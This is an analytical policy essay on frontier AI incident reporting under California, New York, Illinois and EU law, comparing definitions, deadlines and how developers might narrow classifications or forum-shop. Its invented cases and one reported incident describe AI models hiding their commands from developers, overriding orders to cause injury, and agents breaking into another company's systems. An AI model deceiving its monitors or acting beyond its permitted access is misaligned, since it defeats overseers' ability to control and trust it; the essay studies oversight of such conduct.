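# Forum shopping and narrow definitions in frontier AI incident reporting

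## Incident reporting duties and how a developer could choose among them

An AI incident report is a notice that a company sends to a public authority after one of its AI systems causes harm or behaves dangerously. California and the European Union already require such reports from the developers of the most capable models, and New York and Illinois will require them from 1 January 2027. The four regimes overlap because the same few companies offer the same models in all these places, but the regimes differ in what counts as reportable and how fast a company must report it. A company could respond by reading the definitions so narrowly that few events count, or by looking for the authority with the least demanding reporting requirements.

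California's duty comes from the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. The European Union's duty comes from the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the EU as the only jurisdiction with mandatory AI incident reporting as of May 2026, but this overlooks SB 53, which had been in force for four months by then.

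New York's governor approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the March 2026 amendment brought it close to California's text, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan recount in *The new frontier*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, set an effective date of 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day.

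### What a report is for and who decides first

Companies test a model before release, but a test can only look for failures that somebody has thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) gives this as a reason to collect reports after release, when models meet attackers and tasks that nobody planned for. It adds that a record of what went wrong helps others find the cause and avoid a repeat. The California Legislature's findings give timely reports a more urgent purpose, which is to let the government monitor, assess and respond to a threat that may still be under way.

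The two purposes conflict because a warning has to come early, when the company may know little, while a lesson needs a finished investigation. Sidhu and colleagues see no consensus on which purpose reports should serve. The state laws lean towards warning. Each requires a report to contain only a few items, chiefly the date, a plain description and the reasons the event qualifies, and none requires the cause.

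Either way, the authority starts from what the company tells it. If a model tampers with its developer's records, it does so on the developer's own computers, and there may be no outside victim to complain. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as built around the fact that the companies hold much of the technical expertise. In their account, the state therefore trusts the companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check.

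A developer must state why an event qualifies, so it has to classify the event before filing a report. But if it concludes that the event does not qualify, it files nothing, and the authority has no report to review.

Legislatures could have taken most of this decision away from companies by requiring them to report every incident and near miss. Sidhu and colleagues note that some researchers have argued for this, but it would mean more work for the companies that file reports and the officials who read them. All four regimes instead require reports only for serious events. Someone therefore has to judge whether an event was serious enough to report, and the people who have the facts work for the developer.

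The state laws also let members of the public report incidents, but officials only have to review the reports that come from developers. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of the incidents of recent months from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had breached, and the AI firms' own announcements. This offers some reassurance about incidents in which a model attacks an outsider, but much less about those that take place entirely inside the developer's systems.

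A missing report can also mean that nobody at the company noticed the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Five parts of a reporting rule

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study that preceded SB 53, lists what the designer of a reporting system has to specify: the events, the information about them, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, work with seven dimensions, the policy goal among them. To find out whether a company can avoid a report, or get by with an easier one, it is enough to take a rule apart into five:

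1. whom the rule covers;
2. which events count;
3. what starts the reporting clock, meaning the time the company has to report (the event or state of knowledge that starts it is the trigger);
4. how long the clock runs;
5. which authority receives the report.

The real regimes differ on nearly all of these. The state laws cover frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The states call a reportable event a critical safety incident, while the AI Act uses the term serious incident and defines it separately. California allows 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Reports go to the Governor's Office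 of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California and, for general-purpose models in the EU, to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission.

An invented case shows how much depends on each part of the rule. A company with $400 million in revenue uses a coding model on its own software. At noon on Monday 1 March, an engineer notices that the model has switched off the log of its commands for six hours. Nobody is hurt. At noon on Thursday 4 March, the security team concludes that the model did this to hide its actions. Suppose the rule requires every company that trains large models to notify a state safety office within 72 hours of concluding that a model has concealed its actions from its developer. The report is then due at noon on Sunday 7 March. The table shows what happens when one part of the rule changes and the rest stay the same.

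| Part | Changed rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Only companies with over $500 million in revenue | No report |
| Events | Only concealment that leads to an injury | No report |
| Trigger | The first sign of concealment | Due Thursday 4 March |
| Length | 15 days | Due Friday 19 March |
| Recipient | The attorney general | Due Sunday 7 March, to an official who can sue the company |

If the coverage or the list of events changes, no report is required. Under the changes in the later rows, a report is still required, but with the 15-day deadline the safety office learns of the incident 18 days after the engineer did, which is late for a warning.

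The event that starts the reporting clock matters more than the table suggests. Under the original rule, the clock starts only when the security team reaches its conclusion. If the team had taken three weeks instead of three days, the company could have reported that much later without breaking the rule. If the team had never reached a conclusion, the clock would never have started. A legislature can close this gap by starting the clock once the company knows enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, as New York and Illinois have done.

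### Narrow classification and forum shopping

Suppose the invented company's security team writes that the model switched off the log to save disk space, and so classifies the event as a malfunction rather than concealment. The company then has nothing to report. This is narrow classification, which means reading a definition so that an event falls outside the reporting duty.

Forum shopping is a legal term for picking the court most likely to favour one's side. In incident reporting, it means choosing which authority or rule to report under because its requirements are lighter. A company that does this accepts that the event is reportable. For example, it might file with an office that allows 15 days to report and hope that this also satisfies its duty to an office that allows 72 hours.

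Forum shopping and narrow classification have very different consequences for the public. After forum shopping, some authority has a dated document and can ask questions, while narrow classification may leave only an internal memo.

Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether a company reported an event confidentially or decided that it did not have to report it. All three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and the states will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them once a year.

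A developer can read a definition narrowly in good faith. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues, who describe this practice, think such variety does little harm in a catalogue but worry more about it in law, where a definition determines a company's obligations. The state definition, for example, covers a model deceiving its developer only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and two careful teams could easily disagree about what counts as "materially".

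A narrow reading may be right, because the legislatures deliberately set high thresholds for reporting. The absence of a report is therefore weak evidence of evasion. The evidence is stronger when the reading strains the statute's wording. A strained reading is also harder to defend in California, where the Legislature directed that SB 53 "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

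### Why one report does not replace another

As a rule, reporting to a lenient authority does not cancel the duty to report to a strict one, so forum shopping does not work. California's SB 53 makes its duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law" and rules out any reading that would relieve a company of those other duties. The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly used almost the same sentence. An event that meets both the Californian and the European definition therefore requires two reports, each with its own deadline. From January 2027, an event that meets every definition will require reports to five recipients, including both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.

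In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while Californian officials said the event fell below the state's reporting threshold. Notifying the EU had no effect on OpenAI's duties in California, where the company would also have had to report the event if it had met the state's definition. The incident is easy to misread as forum shopping because OpenAI notified only one of the two authorities. It is still open to argument whether the Californian definition really excludes such an event.

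If anything, cumulative duties push a company towards the strictest rule. Crowell & Moring advise developers to run a single compliance programme for all three states and to design their incident response around the shortest deadline. Once a company accepts that an event is reportable everywhere, this takes little extra work, because it has to assemble the facts for the authority with the shortest deadline anyway and can send much the same account to the others. But this approach does not get an event reported if the company has classified it as not reportable.

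Relocating would do little to free a developer from these duties. Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the company has its offices. But New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a developer could keep an unreleased model outside that law by keeping it out of the state. If it ran the model in California instead, it would still have to report incidents to Cal OES.

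The state laws leave a developer two real choices. One, which is minor, is which authority to alert in an emergency. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The laws do not name one, so the developer picks among the police and other public safety agencies with jurisdiction.

The other choice makes ordinary forum shopping possible. Each of the three laws has a deemed-compliance clause, which treats a developer as meeting one law because it meets another. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes these clauses as written with future federal regulation in mind. A state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rule if the federal text is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer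 that declares that it intends to follow the designated standard then satisfies the state's rule to the extent that it follows that standard.

The clauses cover only federal documents, so a report to New York or the AI Office cannot replace one to California. A state's acceptance of a federal standard also does not change a developer's obligations in the European Union.

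## How California, New York and Illinois define and time incident reports

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words. The California Legislature wrote them first, in the version of SB 53 that the governor signed on 29 September 2025. They cover four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)
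2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did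 it. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

Under these thresholds, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it if one technician breaks a wrist. The developer does not have to report $900 million in property damage caused by the same model if nobody is hurt, unless the event also qualifies as deception.

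### Deception that harms nobody

Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm. Short summaries of the law often omit it, which gives the impression that a developer only has to report incidents after someone is hurt.

The category is still narrow, because the model has to deceive its own developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Lying to a customer does not qualify. On its plain wording, the exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception. Developers sometimes give a model the chance to disable its own monitoring to see whether it will, and a model that does so in such a test has not caused a reportable incident. But the exception does not apply if a model tricks its monitor during a test of its chemistry knowledge. This limit also matters for the Hugging Face break-in.

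The hardest condition to apply is "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the legislatures did not say how to measure. If a model hid some of its commands from its developer for an afternoon, one safety team could file a report on the grounds that evading the developer's control is itself a listed route to catastrophe, and that the model's ability to do it once means the risk is higher than anyone thought. Another team could decide not to file because a few hidden commands don't make 50 deaths any more likely.

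SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident a second time, in the Labor Code's whistleblower rules. Under that definition, a theft of model weights counts even if it leads only to property damage. The definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't add to what a developer must report to Cal OES.

### How the California definition shrank

The bill's definition was much wider in July 2025. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, gives the wording at that stage.

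| Event | July 2025 bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or theft | Always reportable | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
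| Deception to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit it | Always reportable | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The committee explained the change in a second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September. It listed the narrowing of some incident categories "to those that actually result in harm" among the amendments made to address opposition. The same round of amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless amended.

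There was a reasonable case for narrowing the July text. Its wording on weights had no threshold, so an employee who opened a weights file without clearance would have triggered a report to the state. Its wording on deception would have covered trivial tricks as well as alarming ones. But the Legislature could have excluded the careless employee by limiting the weights category to theft. Instead, the enacted text would require no report to Cal OES until someone was hurt, even if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world. Even then, the developer might never learn that the injury was connected to the stolen copy.

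The Legislature also left out a duty that the bill's author had accepted in July. It would have required a developer to tell the state when a model first crossed certain capability thresholds that the developer had set. This would have warned officials before any incident and left less to judgement, because a company's tests show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Some changes made the bill stricter for companies. The threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. The reporting duty also came to cover every frontier developer, although the bill's author had agreed in July to limit it to those with over $100 million in annual revenue.

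### New York and Illinois adopt California's words

New York's original RAISE bill, as published by the New York State Senate, used a wider definition. It made certain incidents reportable if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive anyone.

Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to California's law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), her proposal gave companies 15 days and required a report only when an incident had definitely taken place. Legislative leaders won back a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. However, the March 2026 amendment replaced their definition of an incident with California's, which now stands in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). New York therefore has a short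 reporting deadline, but it applies to far fewer events than its legislators first intended.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as closely tracking California's and New York's laws in its definitions and thresholds. The act lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident, in the same order and with the same conditions, and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk.

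An event that falls outside one state's definition falls outside all three, so a developer gains nothing by comparing them to find a more lenient one. A narrow reading that let a developer avoid reporting in one state would also let it do so in the other two.

### When the clock starts

The three laws differ on timing. In California, a developer must report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is inconsistent about the starting point. It first counts the 15 days from the incident itself and later counts them from discovery. If an incident came to light after three months, the first version would put the deadline before the developer knew of the incident.

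The Legislature did not define "discovering" in SB 53. On one possible reading, reflected in Route Fifty's account, California requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened, so discovery comes when the company's inquiry ends. It is equally possible to say that a company discovers an incident when an engineer sees the evidence, whatever a committee concludes later. The Legislature's instruction to construe the law liberally favours the earlier date, but developers cannot be sure until a court or Cal OES settles the matter.

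Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. The more natural reading is that whichever trigger occurs first starts the 72-hour period. A determined lawyer could argue that "or" lets the developer choose between the two and wait for a formal determination. This argument is weak because a company will nearly always have grounds for a reasonable belief before it reaches a firm conclusion, so the second trigger would have almost no effect. Illinois avoids the ambiguity by using reasonable belief alone.

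Under a reasonable-belief trigger, a developer cannot delay the start of the reporting period by postponing a meeting, but it could still do so by not checking its logs, because it would not yet have learned of the incident. None of the three laws specifies whose knowledge counts, so a developer could also argue that it had not "learned" something that only a junior engineer knew.

The 24-hour rule for emergencies in these laws requires a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority, but only if the event is already a critical safety incident. Suppose thieves take a model's weights and announce that they will use them to attack a hospital. Because nobody has been hurt yet, the theft does not meet that definition, so the rule would not require the developer to call the police, though any sensible company would.

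A developer that sends an emergency alert must still file the ordinary report. According to the California committee's analysis, the developer still has 15 days to report to Cal OES after it has alerted law enforcement. Nothing in the New York or Illinois text suggests that the rule is different in those states.

### One incident under three laws

Suppose a large frontier developer offers a model to customers in all three states and also uses it to run the cooling machinery at a data centre in Nevada.

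On Monday 1 February 2027, a fan restarts during a repair and breaks a technician's hand. Everyone assumes the fault is mechanical. At noon on Tuesday 2 February, an engineer reads the logs and finds that the model had overridden an order to keep the fan off. At noon on Tuesday 9 February, a review panel concludes that the company had lost control of the model.

The accident's location in Nevada doesn't matter, because each law covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of [a developer's] frontier models". New York also requires that the model be developed, deployed or operating in the state, and the customers there meet that condition. The injury is minor compared with a catastrophe, but any bodily injury caused by loss of control is enough.

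| State | Event that starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The engineer's finding on 2 February | Noon, Friday 5 February |
| New York | The engineer's finding on 2 February | Noon, Friday 5 February |
| California, early reading of "discovering" | The engineer's finding on 2 February | Wednesday 17 February |
| California, late reading of "discovering" | The panel's conclusion on 9 February | Wednesday 24 February |

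If New York's law allowed a developer to wait for a formal determination, the New York report would be due at noon on Friday 12 February. The Illinois deadline would not change, so the developer would gain little by arguing for this reading.

Suppose the engineer also notices on 2 February that the model is still running fans at two other sites, where people are working, and ignoring orders to stop. The developer then has until noon on Wednesday 3 February to alert an authority that can act, and it must still file its ordinary reports with all three states.

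California is unlikely to hear of the accident as late as 19 days after Illinois, although the deadlines allow it. By noon on 5 February the developer has given Illinois a document explaining why the event is a critical safety incident, under a definition identical to California's. The developer would find it very awkward to tell Cal OES later that it had not discovered the incident until 9 February. California might also learn of the accident from New York, whose office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include an agency in another state.

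Meeting the shortest state deadline in every state is convenient and prudent, but not legally required. A developer that files in California on day 15 has not broken California's rules, even if it told Illinois on day three. No state deadline shorter than California's takes effect until 1 January 2027.

A 72-hour report will often contain little detail. It need not give the cause, so the company in the example could file on 5 February without knowing why the model overrode the order. All three states let a developer amend its report when it learns more, but none of the statutes requires it to. That could change in New York, where the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) authorises the new office to consider requiring further information after an incident.

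### Who receives the reports and who can read them

California's bill originally sent reports to the attorney general. The enacted law sends them to Cal OES, whose *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially. In New York, reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

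Who receives the reports affects enforcement, because the attorney general is the official who can sue over a missing report in each state. In Illinois, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency both receive every report, so the attorney general can notice when a developer reports one incident but not a similar one. New York's office only has to consider passing reports to the attorney general. In California, Cal OES may share reports with other state agencies but does not have to.

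Because incident reports are exempt from public records requests, outsiders will have to wait for the annual summaries, which the states start at different times. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of reports owed to the Legislature. New York's summaries begin in 2028, and Illinois has until 1 January 2029. With so few frontier developers, officials may find it hard to write an informative summary without identifying a company.

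Large frontier developers also send each state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months, unless the developer sets or agrees another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn this way of an event that falls short of a critical safety incident, if the developer thought it serious enough to change its assessment. The summaries are confidential too, and they reflect the company's own view of the risk, so they are a poor check on a company that has convinced itself an event was minor.

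### Fines, and the developers that escape them

A developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation in California. New York and Illinois also cap the fine at $1 million for a first violation, but allow up to $3 million for later ones. In all three states the amount depends on how severe the violation is. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the March 2026 amendment cut New York's maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

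If the developer in the example never reported the accident, and this was its first violation in each state, it would face at most $3 million in penalties in total. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, which makes $500 million a year.

Only large frontier developers can incur these fines. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty section applies only to "a large frontier developer" that fails to do so. California might still be able to bring a case against a smaller developer under other laws, because the Legislature preserved any remedies they provide. New York and Illinois copied this gap in the penalties.

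The gap matters most for young companies with enough investment to train a frontier model well before they have much revenue. The revenue test also uses the preceding calendar year's figures, so a company that took in $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. If it hid an incident in the autumn of 2027, it would have broken the reporting rules of all three states, but none of the three acts would allow a fine.

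Large developers must describe in their published safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can also be fined for not following those frameworks. From 2028, Illinois will require an independent audit every year. The audit covers the framework and the other transparency duties, but not the separate section on incident reports. However, an auditor who checks whether a company followed its procedure for identifying incidents will need to see some of the events it decided not to report.

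## How the European Union defines and times incident reports

The European Union's definition covers many more kinds of harm than the one the three states share, but it leaves out deception that harms nobody. A developer will therefore have to report some events to the EU but not to California, and a few to California but not to the EU.

The AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. The one in Article 55 matters most to frontier developers, because it binds providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A systemic risk comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could do damage across the EU market, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

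Article 55 (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page) requires providers to track and document serious incidents. They must also report "relevant information" about the incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. They must do this "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

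Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which include software for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that providers of these systems report to national market surveillance authorities. The report goes to the authority of the country where the incident happened, so a provider cannot pick the most lenient of the EU's 27 members. Providers generally have 15 days to report, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

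The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The EU then passed an amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 and mainly delays the obligations on many high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When legislators reached agreement in May, Tech Jacks Solutions reported the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The final text kept the fixed delays, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

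It is less clear whether Article 73's start date also moved. The article is in a different chapter of the Act from the main obligations on high-risk systems, so it may formally have taken effect on 2 August 2026. This makes little practical difference, because a provider has nothing to report under Article 73 until the law treats its system as high-risk.

The delay does not affect Article 55. A frontier developer could eventually have duties under both articles, for instance if it sells a hiring tool that runs on its own model. Even then, it might not have to deal with a national authority. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes that the amended Act requires incident reports to go directly to the AI Office for high-risk systems under that office's exclusive competence.

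### What counts as a serious incident

Both articles use the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms. The table lists these harms beside the state definition.

| Event | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Death | One death is enough | Only if it follows from unauthorised access to model weights or from loss of control, or if a catastrophic risk materialises |
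| Injury | Serious harm to a person's health | Any bodily injury, but only from the same causes |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Not listed |
| Rights | Infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Not listed |
| Property | Serious harm | Only if a catastrophic risk materialises, which requires over $1 billion in damage |
| Environment | Serious harm | Not listed |
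| Security breach | Not in the Act's definition, but the Code of Practice lists it | Unauthorised access to weights, if death or bodily injury results |
| Deception of the developer | Not listed | If it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The EU definition covers much more ordinary harm than the three states' definitions do. If a chatbot gives one user fatal medical advice, the provider has to report it to the AI Office but not to any state, because nobody lost control of the model.

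The state laws are stricter than the EU rules in two ways. They require a report of a broken wrist after a loss of control, which may not count as "serious harm" to health in the EU. They can also require a report of deception that has hurt nobody, while the EU would not require one until one of the listed harms had occurred.

DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the Act for leaving many of the definition's terms undefined or vague. The word "irreversible" is an example. If a model shut down a regional power grid for two days, a provider could call the disruption reversible because engineers restored the power. An official could answer that restoring the power did not undo the cancellation of hospital operations. If the provider's reading prevailed, very few blackouts would count under this heading, although a blackout could still qualify if it caused a death or serious damage to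 property.

A provider could also argue that an event involving only a model falls outside the definition, because the definition uses the words "AI system". Article 55 regulates models, and a system is usually a model together with the software around it. The argument seems weak, since a model cannot do anything until software runs it, and accepting the argument would leave the reporting duty in Article 55 with almost no effect.

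### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice gives "without undue delay" a concrete meaning. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code for the Commission, and its safety chapter sets out one way to comply with Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the chapter with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

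Commitment 9 of the chapter deals with serious incidents. The time allowed for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

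A company gets five times as long to report a death as to report a disrupted power grid, probably because officials can still limit the damage from a failing grid.

The days are counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. The company has to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, even without proof. This trigger is close to the one in New York and Illinois and leaves less room for delay than California's "discovering".

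A company may learn that its AI agent was involved in an incident before it suspects the agent of causing it, and the Code does not say how to count the deadline in that case. Suppose a company learns on day 0 that its agent was active on a breached server, but has good reason to blame a human hacker. On day 8, it finds evidence in the logs that the agent was responsible. If the five-day deadline runs from when the company learned of the agent's involvement, it passed before the company suspected the agent. Reporting immediately on day 8 would be sensible, and the Code does allow for "exceptional circumstances", though it does not define the phrase.

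Signing the Code also makes it harder for a company to claim that it didn't know about an incident. Signatories promise to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, a step the state laws do not require. They also promise to tell users and other companies about direct channels for reporting incidents.

### From the first report to the last

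The first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It must also describe the company's response and any action the company recommends to officials. The company notes in the report anything it does not yet know.

Until the incident is resolved, the company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must include a root cause analysis that covers the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. This requirement makes the Code more useful than the state laws for learning from incidents.

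Suppose a signatory learns on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model has probably broken into a hospital's network and copied patient records. Nobody is hurt and the hospital keeps running. The first report is due on Saturday 6 March. If the company files it that day, an update is due by 3 April. If the company resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. If the attack had also irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations, the first report would have been due on 3 March, under the two-day limit. None of the three states would require a report of the break-in as first described, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that met their test.

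The company decides when it has resolved the incident. An incident counts as resolved under the Code once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. A company seems to have little reason to manipulate the date. It could put off its root cause analysis by keeping an incident open, but it would then owe an update every four weeks. Closing the incident too early would start the 60-day period sooner.

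The Code leaves a larger gap for near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A signatory has to report patterns of near misses only if they are connected to a serious incident it is already reporting. A model that tries to break into ten companies and fails each time might therefore never appear in a report.

### Does a security breach count without other harm?

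The five-day deadline may be the Code's most important for AI agents, because an agent can break into a computer without injuring anyone. But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention security breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. A company could therefore read the five-day rule as covering only breaches that also cause one of the harms in Article 3(49), and decide that it need not report a theft of model weights that causes none of them.

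This reading is possible but strained. The drafters listed cyberattacks and the theft of weights on a separate line from death, damage and infringements of rights. That line would matter much less if a breach counted only when it also caused one of those harms. The Code also directs signatories to interpret their commitments in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Many breaches will qualify under the Act anyway. The hospital in the example lost patient records, which are covered by EU data protection law, and that law protects a fundamental right.

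Theft of a developer's own weights is the hardest case because it may expose no personal data. A provider could argue that copying a file does not harm property, and an official could reply that a secret worth billions loses much of its value once it is stolen.

### Signing the Code or showing compliance another way

Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, while the Act requires other providers to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta declined to sign in 2025. OpenAI signed and has since asked California to accept the Code in place of the state's own rules.

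This gives a developer a choice of route, but unlike in typical forum shopping, both routes lead to the AI Office and use the same legal definition of a serious incident. A non-signatory could propose a procedure that allowed, say, 20 days to report a cyberattack, and hope that the Commission accepted it. But it would give up the certainty of a fixed deadline. If it had all the facts on the first day and reported on the fourth, an official could reasonably call the report late, although a signatory would still have had a day left.

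In its 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, the Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the Code. It suggests that other providers compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. The AI Office's first formal requests seem consistent with this. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, the Code's deadlines are probably the benchmark for Meta as well, though it remains unclear how far a non-signatory could depart from them.

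The Code is not law, even for companies that sign it. A signatory that reports a breach on day 7 has missed the Code's five-day deadline, but the Commission could fine it only after finding a violation of the Act. The missed deadline would be good evidence of undue delay, because the company had agreed that five days was enough.

### Models that cause harm before release

Developers often run their most demanding tests on models that no customer has used. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts any research, testing or development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Küsters, writing for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably covers the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the test was internal and the model was unreleased. Küsters adds that Article 55's reporting duty applies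 to providers of models already on the market, which leaves no clear channel for reporting such an event to the AI Office.

The Act's definitions support this argument. Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models, and Article 3(63) excludes from that term models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reads the two exclusions in the same way.

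Other passages suggest the opposite. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, although this seems to mean planned trials rather than an accidental escape. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page states most clearly that a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". However, a recital explains a law's purpose and cannot override its articles.

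The Code also covers unreleased models. Its signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes, under the first recital, development before a model reaches the market. This commitment shows what the drafters thought good risk management required, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities the Act excludes. The commitment has more force when the unreleased model is a new version of one already on the market. The Code treats many versions as the same model, so the developer would find it harder to claim that the model had never reached the market.

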